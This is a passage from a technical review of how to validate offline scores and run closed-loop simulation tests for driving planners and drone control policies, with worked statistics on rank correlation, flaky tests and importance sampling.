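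If a policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, ε is 0.001. Over 100 steps, the bound allows an average of 10 bad steps. Over 1,000 steps, it allows all 1,000 to be bad, so it no longer rules anything out. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

Few systems do as badly as the bound allows. A policy that always gets back to the expert's path within a few steps pays only for those steps, so its extra cost grows roughly in proportion to T. The bound also treats an action as either matching the expert's or not, whereas a steering or altitude command is nearly always off by a little. A simpler model suits that case better. Let e(t) be the drone's sideways distance from its track in metres, starting at zero, and let

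e(t+1) = a × e(t) + 0.05.

Each step multiplies the existing distance from the track by a, then adds an error of 5 cm. The policy steers back towards the track when a is below 1 and further away when a is above 1.

| a | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 m | 0.44 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |
| 1.05 | 0.63 m | 1.65 m | 10.47 m |

With a = 0.9 the drone settles at 0.5 m from its track (0.05 divided by 0.1). With a = 1.05 it is about 10.5 m away after 50 steps and still accelerating outwards. An offline test in which every situation starts on the track would record a 5 cm error for all three, because a has no effect when e(t) is zero.

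Training can change how well a policy recovers from its errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes how early driving networks left the expert's path and then went off the route or crashed. To address this, the training data for ChauffeurNet, a later system, included artificially disturbed paths. Two policies with the same offline score may therefore recover very differently, depending on whether their training included examples of recovery.

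### Three steering networks in 2021

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and closed-loop testing on three neural networks that steer a car from its front camera. They ran 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They chose the scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as rain with a curved road, appeared at least once.

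For the offline test, the simulator produced images with the correct steering angle for each, and the researchers measured the error in each network's predicted angle. For the closed-loop test, each network steered the simulated car. The same simulator supplied the images for both tests, so a difference between real and artificial images can't explain any disagreement between the results.

A network passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane, and the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5°. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° to match the one-metre limit. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h with that steering error would drift about a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds, their cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake.

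| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.6% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

Of the 152 scenarios where the two tests disagreed, 150 passed offline but failed in closed loop. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and their roads were too short for the car to drift a full metre. In one of the 150, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane.

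The counts support the advice to use offline tests for rejecting candidates. Of the 76 offline failures, 74 also failed in the closed loop. Offline passes were much less informative, since 150 of the 194 (77%) failed in the closed loop. The networks failed 83% of all closed-loop runs, so knowing that one had passed offline lowered the expected failure rate by only about six percentage points.

One weakness of the offline score is that it averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction. A network that always steers 1° too far left gets the same score as one that steers 1° too far left and then 1° too far right, although only the second stays roughly in its lane.

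Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used software to search for rules such as "on straight roads, the two tests agree". No rule that predicted agreement was right more than about 71% of the time, and the rules for one network didn't hold for the others. They concluded that offline results could not be used to reduce the amount of closed-loop testing.

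These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks came from a public competition in 2016 and controlled only the steering. An 83% failure rate is also far too high for practical use. Later studies have tested many more systems and, more importantly, used better offline scores.

### From copying a driver to predicting consequences

In driving research, a planner is a policy that outputs a path for the next few seconds. For years, researchers usually scored planners offline by displacement error, the average distance between the planner's path and the one a human driver took. Suppose the human passed a parked van with 1.5 m to spare. A path that leaves 2.5 m is 1 m off, and a path that leaves 0.6 m is 0.9 m off, so the more dangerous path gets the better score.

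Comparisons on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with its own simulator, showed that offline scores can fail to predict closed-loop behaviour. Planners that had learned from human driving got better distance-based offline scores, while planners built from hand-written rules did well in closed-loop simulation. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the method that came top offline did poorly in the closed loop.

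A further problem with offline scores appeared on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. A small network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, matched the lowest displacement errors of its time. About 75% of the scenes involved simple straight driving, so carrying on as before was usually close to what the human had done. A drone benchmark made mostly of level cruising would have the same flaw.

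*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores what a plan would lead to. The planner receives recorded sensor data up to a single moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple top-down model then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Despite the simulation, the test is still offline, because the planner never receives an input that its own actions have changed. The score for each scene is

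NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and is 0 if the car hits another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. The other three terms reward progress along the route (EP), a safe time margin to other vehicles (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A plan that hits a cyclist scores 0, whatever its values on the other terms.

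The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. Holding the same speed and direction scored 79% on the unfiltered recordings and only 22% on the filtered ones. A planner that used only the car's own motion and a direction to follow scored 65.6%, which is surprisingly good without cameras but about 18 points below the planners that had them.

*NAVSIM* compared its offline score with nuPlan's closed-loop results for 151 planners. The score followed those results more closely than nuPlan's own distance-based offline score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. Part of this advantage was built in, because the new score is adapted from nuPlan's closed-loop score and has mostly the same components. *NAVSIM* also warns that a planner with a high score can still drive badly in the closed loop, because the test leaves out other drivers' reactions and errors that build up over time,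 and it recommends using a closed-loop simulator as well.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to include some of that build-up without running a full simulation. They reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions and rendered camera images from positions up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path, at various distances along the road. Each planner plans first from the real recording and then from these shifted positions. Its score for the second stage is a weighted average over the shifted positions, with the most weight on those closest to where its first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores, so a planner that does well on the recorded path but can't recover from a small deviation loses most of its points.

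Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. It needed 13 planning decisions per scene on average, against 80 for the full simulation, although preparing the images took one to two hours per scene. The planners received the true positions of all objects and didn't use cameras, so the correlation provides little evidence about image quality. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the correlation extends to real driving.

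They tested the images separately, using a camera-based planner that had trained only on real pictures. The result is a rare direct measurement of distribution shift:

| Images given to the planner | Planning score |
|---|---|
| Real, on the recorded path | 62.3 |
| Rendered, on the recorded path | 61.0 |
| Rendered, at shifted positions | 44.2 |

Replacing real images with rendered ones lowered the planner's score by 1.3 points, and moving the car off the recorded path lowered it by another 16.8. The planner picked out roads and vehicles about equally well in both rendered sets, which suggests that it could still make out the scene but planned badly from an unfamiliar position. Some of the drop may also be because the shifted scenes start four seconds later, when the traffic may be harder to deal with.

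### Eight planners on two benchmarks

nuPlan is a friendly test for NAVSIM's score because the two share data and ingredients. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, made a harder comparison with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in a different simulator, with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, for example, or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle).

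Wang and colleagues gathered published results for 15 planners and found both scores for eight of them.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
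| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests put the same systems in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference in rank for each planner and n is the number of planners. Here the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. Of the 28 possible pairs of planners, the two benchmarks put 25 in the same order.

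Displacement error did far worse on a partly different group of seven planners. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. Displacement error is a poor guide on either figure, since a useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, with lower error going with a higher driving score.

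The correlation of 0.90 is high largely because it includes the weaker planners. The bottom three are in the same order on both benchmarks, and all the disagreement is among the top five. If we rank only those five, the correlation falls to 0.60. The offline score is therefore less useful for choosing between good planners than the 0.90 suggests.

#### Why SafeDrive fell

Of the eight planners, SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time margin. It ranks third overall on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time. Bench2Drive can also multiply the driving score by 0.7 each time a car drives too slowly.

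Their own data don't fit this explanation very well. Only one of the two versions of the Bench2Drive rules counts slow driving in the driving score. The figures in the table come from the other version, which reports speed separately and allows more time for each route. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the stricter version that counts slow driving. The two planners that overtake SafeDrive in the Bench2Drive ranking also have lower progress scores on NAVSIM (82.3 for VADv2 and 81.8 for Hydra-NeXt, against 84.3 for SafeDrive).

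Some of this may be due to chance, because the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run and most of the published scores come from a single run. SafeDrive is seven points behind Hydra-NeXt and nine behind VADv2, so repeated runs might well narrow the gaps or even put SafeDrive ahead of one of them.

Even so, a closed-loop score with a slowness penalty doesn't measure safety alone, because a planner can also lose points for being late. Under such a score, a search drone that leaves its altitude band by climbing to 180 m but finishes on time could rank higher than one that stays inside the band but finishes late.

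#### The weak link with collisions

The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.83 for NAVSIM's progress term but only 0.45 for its collision term. The lower correlation is a possible concern because a safety test most needs to predict collisions, but there are two reasons not to draw strong conclusions from it.

One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, so small differences could change their order. These scores are near the maximum, but the planners are not close to being safe. A score of 98.5 means an at-fault collision in at least one of every 67 four-second scenes, on a set of difficult scenes. The other reason is that Wang and colleagues compared the collision term with the overall driving score, which also depends on finishing the route. Comparing it with the number of closed-loop collisions instead would have been a more useful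 test for safety.

#### How much eight planners can show

A correlation of 0.90 between eight pairs is unlikely to be pure luck (p = 0.002), but its size is very uncertain. A standard way to get a rough interval is to convert ρ to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. For n = 8, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. For the collision term it runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, and for the progress term from about 0.3 to 0.97. These ranges overlap so much that the data can't show that progress is the better predictor.

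The results from these eight planners also can't show which formula is best. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress terms gives 0.90 too, as do several other combinations. The planners also differ in their cameras, training data and network design, any of which could affect both scores.

### The case for offline scores

Offline scores tend to predict closed-loop behaviour better when the policies are variants of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell along a predictable curve as offline error fell, but this relationship did not hold between families. Offline scores may therefore be more useful to a developer comparing successive versions of one system than to someone comparing products from different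 teams.

Results from robot arms partly support this. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 versions of robot policies in simulation. The usual offline score is the average squared difference between the policy's movements and a human demonstrator's. Huang and colleagues argue that most of this error comes from movements that hardly affect the outcome. A gripper moving a bottle can take a higher or lower path through the air and still succeed, but a small error as it closes on the bottle's neck can make the attempt fail.

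Their alternative counts errors only during these critical intervals. An AI model uses the demonstration videos to mark when the robot makes contact, aligns something precisely or does something risky. The score also applies the smoothing the robot would use in operation and allows for correct movements that are slightly early or late.

The new score strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. Limiting the ordinary score to the critical intervals, with no other change, gave −0.78. Another measure in the study, regret, may be more useful in practice. It is the gap in success rate between the best policy and the one chosen using the offline score. Regret was 42.5 percentage points for the ordinary score and zero for the new one.

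The results also show that "within one family" is too simple a rule. This table gives the rank correlations by what differed between the versions:

| What differed | Versions | Ordinary error | Critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
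| Vision-language model underneath | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Overall design | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

When only the length of training changed, the ordinary error ranked all five versions correctly. When the amount of training data changed, it ranked them almost exactly backwards, so policies with larger errors generally succeeded more often. A team that had checked the score on longer and shorter training runs, then used it to decide how much data to collect, would have been badly misled. The individual figures are rough, however, because each row has only three to six versions.

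Huang and colleagues also compared four policies on a physical arm. They tested four tasks, once with unfamiliar objects and once in unfamiliar surroundings, for eight comparisons in total. The new score ranked the policies in exactly the right order in four comparisons, and the ordinary score did so in one. A random ranking of four policies would be right one time in 24, so a single comparison is weak evidence. For unplugging a device in new surroundings, the correlation was in the wrong direction for both scores (+0.40). For that task and for folding a towel, different people recorded the training and test demonstrations, so the scores may have reflected differences in personal style.

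For a drone, the critical intervals might be the approach to an obstacle or an altitude limit, with hours of level cruising left out. That would be worth trying, but it would need its own validation. Huang and colleagues don't propose their score as a replacement for running the robot, and they consider it less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory, which include many drone missions. Their results also concern task success, and a robot can complete its task dangerously.

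UAVBench's written questions are further from flight than any of these scores. Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* that a driving model could correctly describe a scene, including what mattered in it and why, and still plan a path that led to a collision. The same correct explanation could fit two scenes that called for different speeds. A drone model might likewise choose "descend to 60 m" for good reasons and then descend too fast.

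### How to validate an offline score

A team that wants to rely on an offline score can run similar studies on its own policies. The steps below assume that the team has a closed-loop simulator it trusts. They do not check whether that simulator matches the physical drone.

1. Decide what the score is for. Rejecting bad candidates requires only that offline failures usually fail in the closed loop too. Choosing the best of several versions requires a reliable order. Skipping closed-loop tests for versions that pass offline requires that almost none of them would have failed, and the results from 2021 show how far a score can fall short of that.

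2. Choose a closed-loop result that matches the safety claim. For the search drone, that is how often it leaves its altitude band, and not the share of missions it completes. If the offline score includes a term for altitude errors, compare that term with altitude violations directly.

3. Collect enough policies, and make them similar to the ones that the score will have to separate. Adding a few hopeless policies raises the correlation without making the score more useful. If ρ comes out at 0.90, the rough 95% interval is about 0.53 to 0.98 with 8 policies, 0.76 to 0.96 with 20, and 0.80 to 0.95 with 30. Old versions of the team's own software are a cheap source.

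4. Fix the offline questions, the scoring rule and the pass mark before looking at any closed-loop results. Then run each policy several times on each simulated mission, because one run may put two close candidates in the wrong order.

5. Calculate the rank correlation with its interval, first for all the policies and then separately for those that differ in training length, data, model size or design. Report the regret as well, in units that mean something. If the version with the best offline score leaves the altitude band four times per 1,000 hours and the best available version does so once, the regret is three violations per 1,000 hours.

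6. Count passes and failures in a two-by-two table, as Ul Haq and colleagues did, and work out what share of the offline passes failed in the closed loop. Compare it with the failure rate for all the runs. If the two are nearly the same, an offline pass is telling the team almost nothing.

7. Watch the runs where the tests disagree most. If the drone drifted gradually off course, add offline situations that start off course, as Cao and colleagues did for cars. For a benchmark of written questions this is easy. Take a question in which the drone is at 100 m, rewrite it with the drone at 145 m and climbing, and have a pilot check whether the correct answer has changed.

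8. Test the revised score on policies that played no part in designing it. Otherwise the team may simply have found a formula that suits the policies it already had. Repeat the check when the type of model, the training data or the operating conditions change, and when most candidates start to score near the top.

An offline score that passes all these checks still doesn't give the failure rate needed for a safety claim. Rank correlation depends only on how the drone versions are ordered, so it would be the same if every version left its altitude band ten times as often. The team can use the score to decide which versions to simulate first, but it has to measure the failure rate by counting violations in the simulator.

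## Running closed-loop safety tests in simulation

To count violations in simulation, a team needs a simulated aircraft and world, the drone's flight software, and a rule for what counts as a violation. The UAV Testing Competition, which software-testing researchers have held since 2024, is a well-documented example. Entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles in the path of a simulated drone, and a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. The drone runs the PX4 flight software and its camera-based obstacle-avoidance module, PX4-Avoidance, in a simulator such as Gazebo. The Aerialist test bench runs the flights.

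### Building the simulated flight

The build starts with the vehicle dynamics, a model of how the aircraft moves in response to its motors and the air. Gazebo recalculates the drone's motion at every small time step, which is slow. For a quick preview, *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) replaces this physics with a drone that moves in straight lines at up to 3 m/s and turns at up to 13.5° per second. This is enough to roughly predict a path between boxes, but it leaves out the wind, which matters for the search drone near the airport. With an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 12 m/s crosswind, that drone has to point about 53° into the wind to stay on its line, and its speed along the line falls to √(15² − 12²) = 9 m/s. Each leg of the search grid then takes two-thirds longer than in still air and uses more battery.

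Sensor models convert the true state of the simulated world into the readings the software receives. The drone in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* has a single forward-facing stereo camera, so it has to turn to see what is beside it. If the simulator gave the software a complete map, the drone would never fly into something just outside its view. The pattern of sensor errors matters as well as their size. Satellite position errors that jump around by up to 10 m largely average out, but a position that drifts 10 m to the east and stays there shifts the whole search grid.

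The competition environment is simple. The boxes must not overlap and must fit inside an area of 70 m by 40 m. Shrinah and Eder made theirs 20 m tall, because the rules forbid flying over them, and found that two boxes were enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path. Testing a safety claim requires a richer environment, with an adjustable setting for each operating condition in the claim. For example, runs in a simulator with no crosswind setting can't support a claim about crosswinds.

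Many simulations treat other aircraft and people crudely or leave them out. The competition's obstacles don't move. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models fly drones towards moving targets, but each target in their benchmark, DroneCATS, followed a fixed route whatever the drone did. Near an airport, the simulation needs crewed aircraft that react. A simulated pilot who always notices the drone and turns away would make a reckless drone look safe, so it helps to also run the same encounters with a pilot who never notices, and to record which aircraft gave way.

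The simulation should then run the real autopilot software, because an autopilot can delay, limit or reject the policy's commands. If the policy orders a climb to 180 m and the autopilot enforces a ceiling of 150 m, the drone stays in its altitude band despite the bad decision. The log should record both the bad decision and the drone's actual altitude. Drone benchmarks often skip this layer. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) points out that UAVBench and two similar benchmarks never send a command to autopilot firmware through a safety layer that can reject it. The paper's own suite does this for ten missions and judges each one from evidence recorded in flight. The main DroneCATS suite uses the basic flight controller built into the AirSim simulator, and a smaller suite uses PX4 in the Isaac Sim simulator.

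For a safety claim, the test oracle needs to give a verdict on each run, because averaging across runs can hide a near miss. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) counts a test as dangerous if the closest distance, averaged over three runs, is below 1.5 m. Closest distances of 0.2 m, 2.4 m and 2.4 m average about 1.67 m, so the test would count as harmless even though the drone nearly hit a box in one of the three runs.

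The oracle also has to check the drone's position often enough to catch near misses. Park and colleagues record the true position twice a second, which is adequate for a drone that flies at up to 1.2 m/s. At that rate, a fixed-wing drone flying at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between readings and could pass within 1.5 m of a mast without any reading showing it. The oracle needs a rule for unfinished flights too. In the searches by Shrinah and colleagues, 73 of 900 flights ran past the 500-second limit. A drone that hovers in front of an obstacle until time runs out hasn't come too close to anything, but it shouldn't pass the test, because its battery is limited.

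Finally, PX4 keeps a log of each run. It records sensor readings, commands and motor signals, along with the waypoints the autopilot planned and those the avoidance module replaced them with. After a crash, the log shows whether the module chose a bad path or the drone failed to follow a good one. Logged data can also give early warning of unsafe states. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* found that erratic waypoints came before 64% of unsafe states in one dataset of simulated flights and 89% in another.

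The log must also include the exact versions of the simulator, flight code and policy, the random seeds, and the conditions the simulator actually produced. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. Two runs with the same settings may therefore have had different traffic.

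### Searching for dangerous flights

A single competition flight can take several minutes to simulate, and most flights are uneventful. When Shrinah and colleagues generated 2,716 varied layouts of two boxes, only 265 (about 10%) brought the drone within 1.5 m of a box. Entrants are allowed to simulate only 100 or 200 layouts per mission, so they need a quick way to guess which ones are worth simulating.

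Shrinah and Eder's simplified drone simulation, which won the 2025 competition, runs about ten times faster than the full simulation. It uses the same path planner as PX4-Avoidance. Only the layouts that look dangerous are then run in the full simulator.

The 2026 method needs even less computation because it replaces the flight simulation with a surrogate model, a small neural network that predicts the drone's closest distance to two boxes from their size, position and rotation. Shrinah and colleagues trained the network on flights along one straight stretch of route. To use it on a new mission, they rotate and shift the mission's map until one stretch of its route lines up with the original.

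The search first generates random layouts for 100 rounds and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. For another 100 rounds, it swaps in layouts that make the set more varied, as long as the network still predicts a distance below 1.5 m. Only the final set goes to the full simulator. Of the 900 layouts that Shrinah and colleagues simulated this way, 375 (42%) were dangerous, about four times the share in the random set. Under the competition's scoring rules, the method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026.

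The surrogate is much less accurate on new missions than these results suggest. On layouts like those in its training data, its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.50 m. On the competition's missions it was larger:

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Surrogate's typical error | Dangerous layouts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
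| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

This is probably because a route with several crossings can take the drone past the same boxes again, which never happened in the training flights. An error of 1.46 m is almost as large as the safety limit, so the surrogate is too inaccurate to determine whether a flight is safe. It is still useful for selecting layouts to simulate, because the full simulator checks each one. But the layouts it rejects go unchecked, and some of those may be dangerous too.

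Many of the 375 dangerous layouts may have triggered the same mistake, so they shouldn't be counted as 375 different faults. In the 2026 comparison, the method produced the most varied box layouts on all three missions but ranked only third or fourth for variety in the resulting flight paths. Before reporting a number of failures, a team should use the logs to group them by what went wrong.

### Counting the time the model takes to decide

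Shrinah and Eder assume in their simulator that 100 ms of flight pass during each PX4-Avoidance planning cycle. The calculation took about 8 ms on their desktop computer, and the assumption holds as long as the drone's own computer also finishes within 100 ms. A language model takes far longer, and many simulators pause until it finishes.

On the drone-sized board, LFM2 took a median of 6.3 seconds per decision and H2O Lightning took 16.8 seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 95 m in the first time and about 250 m in the second. If the simulator pauses its clock while the model decides, the simulated drone doesn't move during either decision.

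Pausing the simulator's clock while the model computes its answer can hide a violation. Suppose the search drone has an altitude limit of 150 m and is at 125 m, climbing at 2 m/s, when it queries the model. If the model takes 6.3 seconds, the drone is at about 138 m when the answer arrives, still within the limit. If the model takes 16.8 seconds, the drone is at about 159 m and has already broken the limit. A simulator with a paused clock would record both flights as safe.

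A simulator that runs slowly causes a milder form of the same error. In the Isaac Sim part of DroneCATS, one second of simulated flight takes about 11 seconds of real time, so a model that takes four seconds to respond loses only about 0.4 seconds of flight. Park and colleagues also tested the models in AirSim, where response delays used up much more flight time, and tested some of them on a small physical drone, where time cannot be paused. The table gives the share of flights in which the drone reached its target and the model reported that it had arrived.

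| Model | Median time per decision in AirSim | Isaac Sim | AirSim | Physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 75% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 71% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 s | 18% | 31% | 55% |

The fastest model ranked last of the four in Isaac Sim but first on the physical drone, so a team that relied on the slow simulator would have picked the wrong model for this drone. The simulator's slow clock probably explains only part of the change in ranking, because the scenes and image quality also differed. The fine-tuned model did worse in Isaac Sim even when the target stood still, where a fast answer should matter much less.

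To account for the onboard computer's delay, the simulator can pause while a desktop computer works out the next command, keep the drone flying under its old command for as long as the onboard computer would have needed, and then apply the new one. The delays should cover the full range measured on the onboard computer, not just the median. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation includes the delay automatically, but only if the simulator keeps up with real time.

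A simulation test can also make a model look worse than it is. Park and colleagues found that an overloaded host computer could slow the control loop and make models lose moving targets, so they repeated the affected runs with one simulator per graphics processor.

### Why one run is not enough

Image rendering can also make simulated flights differ on a rerun, as *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* notes. The tested system can itself behave randomly. One of that study's two examples is a lift controller that searches for good assignments partly at random, so its behaviour varies even in a simulator that always runs the same way. The language models in DroneCATS also generate text partly at random.

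Testers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about a third of the scenarios it ran in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which reports this result, lists simulator bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. The share of flaky tests depends heavily on the set-up. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found only 1% to 5%, depending on how it defined a failure.

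The drone competition provides a rough measure of how much results change when simulations are repeated. Under the 2024 rules, Shrinah and colleagues submitted only layouts that had been dangerous in a first simulation. The rules then required three new simulations of each of 60 randomly chosen layouts, and in seven cases the average distance was no longer below 1.5 m. Some of this change is expected, because choosing layouts for a low first result favours those that were low by chance.

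Repeated runs of one scenario are easy to interpret if each run has the same chance of failure, p, and the runs don't affect each other. The chance that all n runs pass is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails a scenario 20% of the time will pass a single run 80% of the time, three runs in a row 51% of the time, and ten in a row about 11% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, or 299 runs if the system fails 1% of the time.

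The formula does not hold if one run affects the next, for example because the simulator keeps an old map in memory. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends starting each run from exactly the same state. A team can also measure how much repeated runs vary. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) ran the same road scenarios repeatedly and compared the variation in the paths of cars and pedestrians with a tolerance. If a drone must stay at least 1.5 m from obstacles, a variation of 1 cm hardly matters, but with a variation of 1 m, any flight passing within about 2.5 m of an obstacle needs many more runs.

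Discarding flaky tests is a poor choice in safety testing, because a scenario in which the drone crashes one time in five is a real finding. Some researchers do discard them, as the 2022 driving study did when building its dataset, which makes sense for training a program to predict test results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when the two agree. Agreement helps a team decide which failures to investigate first, but a failure that appears in only one simulator still needs an explanation.

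### From failures found to a failure rate

In the surrogate search, 42% of the flights were dangerous. A better search would raise that figure without any change to the drone, so it doesn't measure the drone's safety. The 10% from the random layouts isn't a failure rate for real flights either, because Shrinah and colleagues spread the layouts evenly over different kinds of scenario, and nobody knows how often a drone would meet each kind.

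The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw the simulated flights at random from the operating conditions, as often as each condition occurs in reality, and count the failures. But if failures happen mainly in rare conditions, most of the runs will be uneventful. Importance sampling is a way to run the rare conditions more often and then correct for having done so. The estimated rate is

(1/N) × Σ I(i) × p(i)/q(i),

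where N is the number of runs, I(i) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(i) is the probability of that run's conditions in real operation, and q(i) is their probability in the test.

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of real flights, but a team puts them in half of its 1,000 simulated runs. The drone fails in 50 of the 500 gusty runs and in none of the 500 calm ones.

| | Share of real flights | Share of runs | Weight of each failure | Failures |
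|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gusty** | 1% | 50% | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 50 |
| **Calm** | 99% | 50% | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 0 |

The estimate is (50 × 0.02)/1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1% of flights. Without the correction it would be 5%, which is 50 times too high.

The 0.1% estimate is less precise than it looks, mainly because there were too few calm runs. Chance would move the gusty runs' contribution only between about 0.07% and 0.13%. But even if 500 calm runs pass without a failure, the true failure rate in calm conditions could be as high as about 0.6%, because at that rate 500 runs in a row would still pass about 5% of the time. Calm flights make up 99% of real operation, so they could be adding more failures than the gusty ones. A single failure among the calm runs would have tripled the estimate to about 0.3%. To bring the upper limit on the calm failure rate down to 0.1%, the team would need about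 3,000 calm runs without a failure.

If each flight lasts half an hour and a failure means leaving the altitude band, a failure rate of 0.1% equals two excursions per 1,000 hours, so the search drone would not meet its target of fewer than one. Adding the upper limits for calm and gusty flights gives a cautious figure of about 0.7%, or 14 excursions per 1,000 hours.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that gusts occur in 1% of flights. If they occur in 2%, the rate doubles to 0.2%, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. The gust frequency has to come from weather records for the place and season of the operation.

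A surrogate search can't use this correction directly, because it keeps the layouts with the lowest predicted distances and there is no simple way to calculate q(i), the probability that it picks layout i. A team therefore needs one set of runs to search for faults and, after fixing them, a new set sampled with known probabilities to estimate how often the drone still fails. Neither set can establish whether the failures would also happen on the physical drone.

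### Hazards that appear only when the system acts

Some tests fall between written questions and closed-loop simulation. Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, gave language models more than 400 fixed instructions for a drone, some harmless and some dangerous, and asked for program code. Two AI judges assessed each response, and AirSim ran the code to check for collisions. Running the code can reveal a crash that nobody would spot by reading it. But the model writes its whole program before take-off and receives no feedback from the flight, so the test doesn't measure whether it would detect a problem and change course.

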